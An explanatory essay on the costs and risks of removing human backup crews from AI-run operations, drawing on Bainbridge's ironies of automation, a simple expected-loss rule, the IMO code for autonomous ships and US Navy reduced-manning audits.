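# Backup crews for AI-run operations: what organisations save by removing them and what they risk

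## What a backup crew is for and what it costs

Organisations now use automated systems for a lot of work that trained people used to do, from steering ships to approving loans. Once such a system works well, its owner has to decide whether to keep people who could take over if it failed. In most weeks it does not fail, but the owner still has to pay them and keep them in practice, and they probably do any practice work by hand more slowly than the system would. Without them, a failure that a few skilled people could have handled in an hour may stop the whole operation.

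The money saved by removing a backup crew appears in the budget, but most of the added risk does not. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of an AI laboratory at the bank Santander, observe in *When Not to Automate* that the usual return-on-investment calculation for automation counts cost per transaction, processing time and error rates. It leaves out the know-how lost when people leave and the slack that used to absorb failures.

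### Terms

A *backup crew* is a group of people an organisation keeps available, on site or remotely, to do a task when the automated system that normally does it cannot. A crew is one kind of *fallback*, which is any arrangement that takes over after a failure, whether that is people, a second system or a planned stop. A planned stop works only if the system has a *safe stop*, a state in which it can halt and wait without causing serious harm. A lift has one because it can halt at a floor with its doors open, but an airliner over the ocean does not.

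The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses similar ideas in the voluntary code for autonomous ships that it adopted in 2026. The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), defines a "fallback state" as a predefined state that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its stated capabilities and limitations. The "fallback response" covers entering that state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering from it. Even a ship that can stop safely without people may need them to get going again.

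*Remote assistance* means staff who advise automated vehicles that ask for help. SAE, the engineering society whose standard J3016 defines many of the terms used in automated driving, separates this from remote driving, in which a person outside the vehicle takes control, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021). BSI (2023), the British standards body, adapted SAE's definition and added that remote assistance does not include driving, fallback or any immediate safety-critical intervention. An assistant can therefore help a vehicle that is stuck on a question, but if the driving system fails, the vehicle has to stop without the assistant's help. A *remote operations centre* is where people on shore monitor or control a ship, and its staff may have powers that remote assistants lack.

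*Readiness* is the share of the loss from a failure that the backup crew would prevent. It ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on more than skill. If a crew notices nine in ten failures in time to act, and prevents the entire loss in two-thirds of those, its readiness is 0.6. *Deskilling* is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a system has taken it over and people no longer practise it.

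*Engagement* is the share of the work that people still do although the system could do it. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, treat it as a firm's choice. In their model, more engagement lowers today's output, because the workers they consider are worse at the job than the AI, but it builds or preserves skill for later. They also separate an AI system's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). The firm loses more output by having people do the work when the AI is more capable, and it needs them to take over less often when the AI is more reliable.

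### Four kinds of loss

In the simplest case, one unit fails while the rest of the fleet carries on. For example, a ship loses its navigation system or a vehicle stalls at a junction. Because such failures happen at different times, a small crew can cover many units at a low cost per unit.

A *common-cause failure* is one event, such as a bad software update or a power cut, that disables many units at once, or disables a system together with its backup. A crew that could easily handle one stalled vehicle at a time then has several hundred to deal with, and its own screens may be dark. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues argue that AI systems tend to fail together under novel, adversarial or ambiguous conditions, and that people add protection because they do not share those failures. This is true only to the extent that the people have separate information. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity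 under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model staff standing in for an automated checker. They give the example of a human reviewer and a second AI model that are not independent safeguards because both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

A supplier may also withdraw a system that still works. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, lists vendor withdrawal among the reasons organisations stop using AI systems, alongside regulatory action, public backlash and second thoughts about cost. An outage usually ends within hours or days, but after a withdrawal the organisation must do the work some other way until it has found and installed a replacement. Frimpong argues that organisations often assume their old abilities will return by themselves once the system is gone, when skilled staff may have left and those who remain may have lost confidence in their own judgment. This is plausible, but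 his evidence for it is thin. One of his two cases is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and he concedes that no independent account shows how years of exposure to the tool affected the recruiters.

His other case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, illustrates a system that keeps running but gives wrong results. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model that flagged benefit claims as possible fraud and treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and its criticism of the agency went well beyond the software. This kind of failure sets off no alarm, so a backup crew that waits to be called will not step in for years.

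Industrial control engineers met the same problem long before machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Where they don't, somebody has to look for faults. Gan and Gan propose regularly scoring the automated checker on fresh cases drawn from current work, since a falling score reveals a loss of accuracy before anyone declares an outage. A reserve of skilled people is useful only once the problem has been detected.

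### Why organisations remove the crew

The obvious cost of a backup crew is wages, which are the same in a year without a failure as in a year with one. If its members also do part of the routine work to keep up their skills, the organisation loses some output as well.

People also make mistakes, and adding people to a good system can make the result worse. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which found that people and AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was the stronger. They also cite a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. These findings are a reason to keep people out of routine decisions while the AI is running, but they have little bearing on whether anyone should be available when it is off.

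People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies going back to 1950, which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write a log does not help, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, no one can check its decisions as it makes them. An automatic alarm would be better and cheaper than paying someone to watch a working system all night.

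The best argument for removal, I think most engineers would agree, does not depend on human weakness at all.

Bainbridge advised letting a process shut down automatically if it can do so simply and at low cost. Gan and Gan similarly conclude that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if a second checking system remains, or if it can safely delay the decision or suspend the service.

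### Why some organisations keep it

Designers can automate only what they can specify in advance. Bainbridge complained that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator whatever they could not think how to automate. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, so somebody has to notice the cases they miss. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a follow-up to her paper, extends the point to the whole profession, arguing that engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, yet few of their usual solutions would work without it. That variability also produces errors, so the argument is stronger for unforeseen events than for routine ones.

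Bainbridge quotes Bibby and colleagues, who wrote in 1975 that even highly automated systems, such as power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them. An organisation that removes its operators may still have to pay technicians, so it may save less than the cut in headcount suggests.

The remaining argument is independence from suppliers. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call it "automation sovereignty", an organisation's capacity to keep control over its consequential decisions as AI advances. They try to measure it with a protocol that scores each role from 0 to 1 on several risks. The resilience score combines how well the organisation could recover by hand, how well it would spot novel threats, and how many other systems depend on the role. A role stays human if it scores 0.70 or more. In one of their examples, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback,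 poor detection of novel threats and three dependent systems scores about 0.61, so this test would let it be automated. Experts at the laboratory set the weights by internal consensus, and a more cautious panel could easily have reversed that result, so the protocol is more useful as a list of things to ask about than as a measurement.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in a 1983 paper that automation takes away the practice its human backup depends on. The paper is mostly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

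An operator who used to run a chemical process by hand and now watches a computer run it still needs manual skill to take over. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so Bainbridge reasoned that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the instruments, because a strange reading might come from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

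The operator also needs to know the process. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator answering an alarm doesn't have that time, and has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

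She added that the first people to monitor an automated plant are its former manual operators, who rely on skills from the old way of working. Later recruits will not have those skills. An emergency drill may therefore go well in the first few years and still be a poor guide to how a crew would perform fifteen years later.

She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She based this on studies of skill and memory and did not measure how skills decay in automated plants; evidence on staff who work with AI came much later. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period each shift or practise on simulators. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training has to teach general strategies. Only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that does its damage within seconds.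 She held that engineers should not build a process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For somewhat slower failures, well-drilled responses can give operators time to think.

Some regulators set a minimum for practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rule for licensed reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Few offices that use AI have anything comparable. Gan and Gan warn that including reviewers in a process diagram does not show that they can still recognise the relevant errors, and that promising to retrain them later cannot protect decisions made before the training takes effect. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, recommend rehearsing,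 under real time pressure, for periods when the AI tool is unavailable or degraded. They also suggest tracking who handles the difficult cases, because a team that sends them all to the same specialist looks well coordinated but is fragile.

### A simple rule

A first estimate of whether a crew is worth keeping needs four numbers. Let *C* be the crew's yearly cost, *p* the yearly probability of a failure, *L* the loss if the failure happens and nobody steps in, and *r* the crew's readiness. The organisation should keep the crew if

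$$C < p \times L \times r.$$

The right-hand side is the loss the crew prevents in an average year. In an invented example, a crew costs 1.0 million a year, the probability of failure is 2% a year, and a failure would lose the organisation 100 million. Without a crew, the organisation would lose an average of 2.0 million a year, and readiness determines how much of that loss the crew prevents.

| Invented example (millions a year) | Cost | Loss prevented | Balance |
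|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Readiness 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Readiness held at 0.6 by practice costing 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | +0.1 |

The crew pays for itself at any readiness above 0.5. If its skills fade until readiness is 0.4, the organisation would do better to let it go, and a manager who looked only at that year's figures would be right to say so. But 0.1 million spent on practice restores 0.4 million of prevented loss. The worst choice in the table is to pay for the crew and save on the practice. (How much practice is best is a harder problem, which needs a model of how skill decays.)

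A change in one input can change the others. Suppose a better version of the system halves the probability of failure to 1%. Expected losses fall to 1.0 million a year, so even a perfect crew would only break even. If Bainbridge was right, the crew of a more reliable system also gets less practice, so *r* falls along with *p*. With a 1% probability of failure and a readiness of 0.4, the crew prevents losses of 0.4 million a year, less than half its cost. Improving the system therefore weakens the financial case for the crew in two ways, unless the organisation comes to depend on the system so heavily that *L* rises too.

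*L* should be the loss that would remain after using any cheaper fallback. If a safe stop would limit the damage to 20 million, the crew at readiness 0.6 would prevent only 0.24 million in losses a year at the original 2%.

We can learn almost nothing about *p* from a short record. A system with a 2% yearly chance of failure has about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one, and a system with a 0.2% yearly chance has about a 99% chance. Five years without a failure therefore hardly distinguish the two, yet the crew is worth ten times as much for the first system as for the second.

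### What the rule omits

Common-cause failures multiply the loss, because many units stop together, and lower readiness, because the crew is too small for the event or has lost its own tools in it. An organisation that estimates *r* from single failures will therefore overestimate it for the failures that cause the largest losses. Deciding role by role has a similar flaw. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues point out that a process whose steps are each safe to automate may still lose its resilience as a whole, as manual fallbacks deteriorate and dependencies multiply.

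The rule also uses average losses, so it does not account for the risk that a single loss will destroy the organisation. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one failure in twenty years is about one in three. Suppose the firm in the example has reserves of 50 million. One crew might always cut the loss from 100 million to 40 million, while another might prevent the whole loss six times in ten and none of it the other four. Both crews have a readiness of 0.6, so the rule gives them the same value, but with the second crew four failures in ten would bankrupt the firm.

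For such losses, a minimum standard may make more sense than an average. Financial firms use a version of this called an *impact tolerance*, the longest or largest disruption of a service that a firm has declared it can accept. Gan and Gan note that a minimum standard is practical because nobody has to estimate how likely a rare interruption is. But it can cost more than the expected losses would justify, and someone has to decide that the extra protection is worth the money.

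Finally, a firm counts only its own share of *L*. If customers and bystanders would bear 70 of the 100 million, the crew at readiness 0.6 is worth 1.2 million a year to everyone but only 0.36 million to the firm that pays for it. The firm therefore removes the crew, which is the correct decision by its own accounts. Gan and Gan simulated an organisation in this position. It kept enough human skill to catch 50% of errors at the start of an interruption when it bore all the harm from undetected errors, but only enough to catch 23% when it bore 30% of the harm. Liability rules can shift more of the loss back to the firm, but only up to what it can pay.

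## Cargo ships that sail without a crew on board

A cargo ship in mid-ocean can often stop its engine and drift for hours without harm, but in a narrow strait the same ship might run aground within an hour. An owner who removes the crew needs another fallback for the parts of the voyage where the ship can't safely stop, and also has to replace the crew's work besides navigation.

### What the crew does besides steering

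On the bridge, the officer of the watch keeps a lookout by sight and hearing, as the international collision regulations require, and compares the instruments with the view from the window. Below deck, engineers clean filters, replace seals and restart the generators after a blackout. Other crew members check that the cargo has not shifted, handle the mooring lines and drop the anchor. The crew also fights fires on board, since the nearest fire brigade ashore may be days away.

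Much of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) concerns the equipment that would have to replace these people. For example, a sailor who smells smoke can open a door and look, but a ship without a crew needs detectors in every space with a fire risk and a separate way to confirm that an alarm is genuine. Staff ashore need to locate the seat of the fire, operate each extinguishing system individually, and track smoke and temperature in neighbouring spaces. They also have to monitor the ship's stability, because water pumped aboard can make it capsize. IMO asks that a ship stay under control, or enter a fallback state, after a fire in any single compartment linked to its controls. The requirement does not cover a fire that spreads to a second such compartment.

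Repairs are harder to do from shore. The code allows the qualified people who check and correct faults to work on board or remotely, but an engineer ashore can only switch from a broken pump to a spare, not fit a new seal. A crewless ship therefore needs enough duplicate machinery to reach port despite breakdowns, and a repair team waiting there. US Navy ships built for small crews have similarly relied on maintenance ashore.

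One reason to remove the crew is their own safety. On 25 November 2026 the tanker *Med Emre* capsized off Ibiza. Spanish authorities rescued all 17 people on board, but one later died in hospital, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief tells shipping nations to deliver on global emissions deal* (2026). At the meeting covered in that article, IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, spoke about seafarers killed in the conflicts around the Strait of Hormuz, the Black Sea and the Red Sea. The simple rule for valuing a backup crew counts only the losses that the crew prevents. Because crew members may themselves be harmed at sea, an owner should subtract that risk from the crew's value.

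### What the owner might save

The cost of crewing a ship varies with the type of ship, its flag and the countries its seafarers come from, and so does the cost of sailing without a crew. An invented example can still show which parts of the calculation matter most.

Suppose a ship's crew costs 1.5 million a year, including food, travel and insurance. The owner spends an extra 10 million on duplicate machinery, sensors and remote firefighting equipment so that the ship can sail without a crew. Spread over twenty years, this equipment costs 0.5 million a year, ignoring interest, and repair teams in port cost another 0.3 million.

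The owner also needs people ashore. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If each employee works 1,700 hours a year, the desk needs just over five people, who cost about 0.62 million at 120,000 each. The saving depends on how many ships share the desk.

| Invented example (millions a year) | Crew cost avoided | Equipment and repairs | Share of the desk | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
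| One ship per desk | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Three ships per desk | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Six ships per desk | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

An owner who runs one ship per desk moves the work ashore but saves almost nothing. Going from one ship per desk to three saves about 0.4 million per ship, while going from three to six adds only about 0.1 million. At 6% interest, the equipment costs 0.87 million a year instead of 0.5 million, and the saving with three ships per desk falls to about 0.12 million.

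The owner has to weigh this saving against the losses that the crew would have prevented. Suppose the ship has a 2% yearly chance of a fire or breakdown that would cost 50 million if nobody on board dealt with it, and that the crew's readiness is 0.5. The crew then prevents losses of 0.5 million in an average year, slightly more than the saving with three ships per desk, even before interest. But the 10 million of extra equipment should prevent some of the same losses. If it prevents half of them, the crew is worth only 0.25 million a year and the owner saves money by removing it, at least before interest. The result depends on how well untried equipment handles rare events, and an owner knows very little about that before building the ship.

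Plans for such ships normally include sharing shore staff. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes an onshore bridge crew that can monitor several vessels at once. If an owner follows the code, however, the remote operations centre needs a separate minimum safe manning document for each ship, setting out the smallest staff that may operate it, and an approved plan for dividing watches and other tasks among the ships. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval.

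### What the code covers

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary, and almost every provision is worded as what an owner, ship or government "should" do. The code covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and their remote operations centres. It applies only where the flag state considers the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient for a ship's autonomous or remote functions. It excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships on non-commercial service. Its standard throughout is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

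A ship counts as autonomous under the code only if its technology supports or replaces functions that people on board would otherwise perform. More automation is not enough by itself. IMO wants governments to apply the provisions to each such function separately, even when people on board are doing other jobs. A ship with remote navigation can therefore come under the code even if it has a full engine-room crew.

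The four degrees of autonomy often used in articles about autonomous ships come from the Committee's earlier preparatory work and do not appear in the code. The Legal 500's *Autonomous Ships, Emerging Risks* (2026) still listed them in November 2026. At degree one, seafarers on board run the ship with some automated processes. Degree two is remote control with seafarers on board, and degree three is remote control without them. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions itself. The list also includes a degree zero for ships with no autonomous features.

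In the code, IMO uses "modes of operation" instead of degrees of autonomy. For each function and each phase of the voyage, the owner specifies who or what performs the function, who supervises it and where they are. One ship might navigate itself in open water, be controlled from shore near the coast and need people to moor it in port. No single degree would describe that ship, and a ship with a high degree of autonomy might still need a crew for everything except navigation.

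### The master and the people ashore

Every ship under the code has a human master, who is responsible for it in all modes of operation and should have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one may be in charge at a time. Each needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over.

If anyone is on board, the master should be on board too. This provision makes it less attractive to remove only part of the crew. An owner who wanted to remove the navigators but keep two technicians to look after the engine would also need a master on board, and would be paying for a small crew as well as a shore centre.

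Remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to those that the international convention on seafarers' training requires, plus training in remote work. They should also take part in their ship's drills. IMO's stated goal is for them to "always be able and prepared to take over" from the autonomous functions, but its code sets no minimum number of hours at the controls, unlike the American rule for reactor operators.

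It also allows a flag state to count remote work as time at sea when operators renew their certificates. The first remote operators will probably be experienced seafarers, but under this provision they could keep renewing their certificates without returning to sea. Bainbridge's warning about the generation that follows the manual operators applies here, since later recruits may have handled a ship in bad weather only from a desk.

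The centre should be secure against unauthorised access, and its failure should not leave any ship in an unsafe state. Two places should never control a ship at the same time, and both the ship and the centre should show clearly which has control. If intruders get into the centre's systems, staff should be able to cut its communications with the ship through a separate mechanism. Another control location can then take over if one is available. Otherwise, the ship should enter a fallback state and wait for a secure centre.

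### Fallback states

The code treats failures in stages. Each system has limits within which it works as intended, and the ship has an "operational envelope", a description of its capabilities and limitations. If a system exceeds its limits but the ship can stay within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue. If the ship cannot stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state. If that is not enough, the owner's contingency plan applies.

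The IMO does not specify what a ship should do in a fallback state. Instead, the owner fills in a table in the official record attached to the ship's certificate, listing each fallback state, the conditions for entering it and the response. Each response should be testable, and being in a fallback state should not create an intolerable risk. Where the risk assessment requires it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The anchor should work automatically or by remote control.

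This flexibility leaves much of the difficult work to engineers. In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot, who co-chairs the marine engineering institute's group on autonomous ships, calls fallback "possibly the most complex part of the Code". He asks how a ship will detect that it is approaching its limits, and what evidence would show that its fallback behaviour remains safe. He expects these questions to be much harder to answer for a harbour tug among crewed traffic than for a coastal survey vessel. He still supports a goal-based code, because the technology is changing too quickly for detailed technical rules.

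IMO also asks designers to plan for single failures and for common-cause failures, where one foreseeable event affects several systems at once. The protection should consist mainly of independent layers. The communications link has a narrower requirement, which is to keep its full capacity after a single failure. The owner decides on further redundancy from the risk assessment. If communications fail after a security incident, the ship should enter a fallback state and stay in it until a secure link returns, for which IMO sets no time limit.

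### When satellite positioning and the shore link both fail

Suppose a crewless container ship is passing through a strait at 12 knots, with traffic around it and a shoal 3 nautical miles to one side, and someone ashore switches on a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out the weak signals from navigation satellites. The ship's electronic chart, the autopilot that keeps it on its track, and the reports it broadcasts to other ships all lose its position.

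The navigation system should detect that it has left its limits. That is fairly easy with jamming, because the satellite signal is gone. It is harder with spoofing, in which someone transmits false signals that produce a believable but wrong position, so the system has to compare the satellite position with other evidence, such as radar echoes from the coast.

For a while the ship can estimate its position from its last known position, heading and speed. In half an hour at 12 knots it covers 6 nautical miles, and an undetected cross-current of half a knot would push it about 460 metres sideways. On a conventional ship, an officer would correct the estimate by measuring distances to landmarks on the radar, taking bearings by eye and checking the depth. Software can match the radar picture to the chart if the designers have provided for it. If that works well enough, the ship is only in a degraded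 state and can continue.

Next, the link to shore fails. The jammer may have caused this, because some satellite dishes use the ship's position to aim themselves, and a jammer can also block the frequencies that carry data. A crew on board would lose contact with the office but keep navigating. On the crewless ship, the master ashore can no longer see the radar picture or override the ship's decisions.

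The ship now has to use a fallback that someone chose before the voyage. It might slow down and continue by radar, which keeps it manoeuvrable but takes it further without supervision. It might anchor, although in a traffic lane it would obstruct other ships. If it stopped its engine and drifted towards the shoal at half a knot, it would run aground in about six hours. If someone knew the ship needed a tug, one could arrive from a nearby port in that time.

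A further fault would widen the difference between the ships. If debris blocks a cooling-water filter and the engine stops, an engineer on board can clean the filter. The crewless ship can switch to duplicate equipment, but if that is blocked too, it needs a tow. IMO anticipates this by asking for towing gear that works remotely or automatically where there is no other quick way to deploy it, though only automatic gear would work with the link down.

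| Event | Crew on board | Nobody on board |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position lost | An officer uses radar, bearings and depth | Software matches radar to the chart, if designed to |
| Shore link lost | The master keeps control | The ship enters a predefined fallback state |
| Another ship calls by radio | An officer answers | At best, an automatic reply |
| Engine stops | Engineers attempt a repair | Duplicate equipment, then a tow |
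| Link and position return | The officer checks the position and continues | The remote master has to reconstruct the situation before taking over |

The table assumes a crew that can do all this. An officer who has followed a satellite position on a screen for ten years may be slow at taking radar distances, and may trust a spoofed position for longer than a well-designed program would. Software can also check the radar many times a minute all night. In the first minutes of simple jamming, the crewless ship might do at least as well as the conventional one. The crew becomes more valuable as the failure lasts longer and more things go wrong, because nobody can write a predefined response for every combination.

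Jamming also affects every ship in the area at once. Ten conventional ships in the strait have ten crews, while the operators of ten crewless ships might share two or three desks and would lose contact with all ten. When the links came back, each ship would need attention immediately. Under the code, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of a ship from the moment an emergency alarm sounds until the emergency is over. An owner who plans for one emergency at a time would not have enough people, the same problem that remote staff for robotaxis had in San Francisco in December 2025.

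Better communications would solve part of the problem. According to IMO (2026), the Committee also adopted rules in May for a new data exchange system that can replace the one ships now use to report their positions. The new system adds authentication, which should make false reports harder to send. The rules should take effect on 1 January 2028. A ship without a satellite position would still have to work out its position by other means. At the same session, the Committee noted a view that its work did not yet deal sufficiently with connectivity. According to IMO's report of the session, the proposed remedies were to analyse network capacity and to introduce oversight similar to that of the existing maritime distress system.

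### Rescuing other people

A ship's crew may be the only help within reach of people on another ship or in the water. The master's duty to assist people in distress still applies when the master is ashore. IMO asks for a rescue plan specific to each ship, rescue equipment that people can use safely whether or not a crew is on board, and somewhere safe for survivors to stay. Survivors should also be able to communicate with the remote operations centre.

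These provisions would help someone who can climb a ladder and follow instructions. A crew can also launch a boat, lift an unconscious person out of the water and treat hypothermia. The rescue provisions are hard to reconcile with the provision that the master must be on board whenever other people are, since a remote master can't join survivors in mid-ocean. IMO will presumably have to make an exception in the binding version.

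The owner earns nothing from this ability to rescue strangers, so a commercial calculation of the crew's worth will leave it out.

### Why most autonomous ships still carry a crew

The IMO describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as "currently limited", with a growing number in successful trials, but gives no count of crewless cargo ships. The Legal 500 reports that no ship at degree four exists and that most autonomous ships run on short routes. Its best-known example is the *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric ship that can hold 120 standard containers and has carried fertiliser in Norway since 2022. A short coastal route is a sensible place to start because repair teams are close by, and an electric ship has no diesel engine to maintain.

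Larger projects are testing the automation of parts of the crew's work. IMO noted in May that Japan has held trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres in the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* describes an inland container vessel that navigated through the port of Rotterdam. PortNews' *HD Hyundai Samho, Avikus and ClassNK test autonomous navigation* (2026) covers a Korean project that will test an autonomous navigation system on a gas carrier now under construction. The partners want to find out whether the system is technically feasible on that ship before they consider others.

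A project for a very large ore carrier shows why such ships will continue to carry people. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes the plan, on which the ship's owner, Polaris Shipping, is working with a shipbuilder, a software company and ABS, an American organisation that sets and checks technical standards for ships. The bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passages. Officers would stay on board for the approach to port, and engineers would stay for the engine. The article reports that many in the industry see this as the most realistic form of autonomous shipping in the near term.

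A ship that sometimes leaves its bridge empty saves hours of watchkeeping but doesn't necessarily save wages. The owner could cut costs only if the flag state accepted a smaller crew, or if officers freed from the night watch took over other work. The officers also face the takeover problem that Bainbridge described in plant operators. If an officer answering an alarm needed the same quarter to half an hour to take over, a ship at 12 knots would travel 3 to 6 nautical miles in the meantime. An empty bridge therefore makes sense where the nearest danger is much further away than that, as it usually is in open ocean.

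### Owners, seafarers and the timetable

Companies that operate vessels remotely say they are moving people ashore rather than doing without them. MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* gives the view of Ocean Infinity, which runs survey and surveillance vessels. Its onshore staff oversee several uncrewed vessels at once and intervene when necessary. The company argues that this spares people harsh conditions at sea and gives them more time for work that needs their judgment. This is good evidence that remote operation can work for survey and surveillance, but weaker evidence that it can work for a cargo ship, which has a heavy cargo to look after and may be weeks from its next port.

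Companies developing the technology want predictable rules. One Sea, an association of such companies, asked the Committee for standardised data collection, a search for barriers to the technology's use, and strict deadlines for a binding code. The deadlines also matter to owners considering a crewless ship, because a ship lasts for decades and the rules may change soon after its delivery.

The main issue for seafarers is jobs. LISCR's *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026), from the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, records concerns in the Committee about a just and equitable transition that would preserve jobs, particularly for seafarers from developing countries. Delegates also wanted the Committee to consider the effects on countries that supply seafarers, and to settle training and certification questions. New jobs ashore may not go to the people who lose the old ones. In the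 invented example, six ships that each used to have a crew share a desk with about five employees, and the owner can put that desk in any country with a suitable centre.

If a remote operator can't take over a crewless ship, its owner loses money, but seafarers on a nearby conventional ship could die in a collision. Those seafarers have no say in how many ships the operator supervises.

The Committee has planned an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies would report how the voluntary code works in practice. Its working group ran out of time in May before discussing a framework for that phase. The framework is among the tasks for the next session, from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Until there are binding rules, national authorities can set their own conditions. For example, the US Coast Guard issued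 guidance on 1 June 2026 for officials who evaluate unmanned and remotely controlled vessels, as National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports.

The IMO plans to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Under an earlier timetable reported by the British Marine Federation, the voluntary code would have been ready in late 2024 and the mandatory one in force at the start of 2028. Several delegations consider 2032 unrealistic and have suggested 2036. The working group agreed that the date was ambitious but kept its 2030 target for adoption. An owner ordering a ship in 2026 has good reason to include crew cabins, because the ship could spend most of its working life under rules that nobody has written yet.

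## US Navy ships built for small crews

The US Navy began cutting the crews of its surface ships in 2001, partly because it expected technology to do some of their work. Auditors have since compared the savings with the costs, whereas the savings from crewless cargo ships are still mostly estimates. The Navy kept most of the sailors, so its experience is evidence about smaller crews rather than crewless ships.

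The Navy had good reason to try smaller crews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2003), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the crew the largest single expense over a ship's life.

### How the Navy cut the crews

The Navy's "optimal manning" programme started with trials on a cruiser and a destroyer, where analysts looked for work at sea that the crew could drop or combine. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010), the Navy stopped posting port and starboard lookouts in ordinary conditions and merged several watch positions into one. It extended the changes to its other cruisers and destroyers in 2004.

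The Navy sets the size of a ship's crew by adding up the hours of work at sea, including some allowances, and dividing the total by the hours in a sailor's standard week. In February 2002 it lengthened that week from 67 to 70 hours. It also halved the allowance for preparing a job and clearing up afterwards, from 30% to 15%, and cut another for lost productivity from 20% to between 2% and 8%. The longer week alone reduces the required crew by about 4%, or about 14 of the 324 enlisted sailors that a destroyer needed in 2001, without reducing the work.

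Officials told GAO that they had changed these standards to bring the calculated crew down to the number of positions the Navy was already funding. They defended the change by saying that the ships had long sailed with fewer people than the calculation required. They also cited a study that supported a longer working week, but it covered only one ship and warned against applying its findings to others.

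By 2009 the average number of enlisted sailors had fallen from 342 to 291 on cruisers and from 290 to 240 on destroyers, cuts of 15% and 17%. The Navy left work in port out of its calculation of crew sizes because it assumed that crews were busier at sea. In port, many sailors are on leave or away on courses, and the rest must both guard and repair the ship. Crews said that guard duty had grown since the Navy tightened its anti-terrorism rules, and that repair shops ashore had shrunk, leaving them more of the repairs.

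In 2003, while crews were shrinking, the Navy replaced a six-month course for new officers with a set of computer discs, which saved about $50 million a year. Leaders on the 11 ships that GAO visited generally said that people trained by computer needed more teaching on board, but the smaller crews had fewer people to teach them.

### Savings and maintenance costs

GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (May 2017) reported that higher maintenance costs had offset the savings on personnel. That September, John Pendleton, the director who led the audit, gave the Senate figures for each type of ship in *Navy Readiness* (2017), comparing the start of optimal manning with fiscal year 2015. The last column here adds his two figures together.

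| Change in average yearly cost per ship (millions of 2015 dollars) | Personnel | Maintenance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | −0.7 | +12.7 | +12.0 |
| Destroyers | −0.6 | +9.3 | +8.7 |
| Amphibious assault ships | −10.8 | +14.7 | +3.9 |
| Dock landing ships | +0.8 | +8.8 | +9.6 |
| Aircraft carriers | −14.6 | +41.0 | +26.4 |

The totals are based on the assumption that the personnel column is in millions of dollars, as the published table's caption says, although one heading calls it a percentage. The savings on cruisers and destroyers look tiny partly because the Navy had begun restoring sailors in 2010, so the deepest cuts must have saved more than the 2015 figures show.

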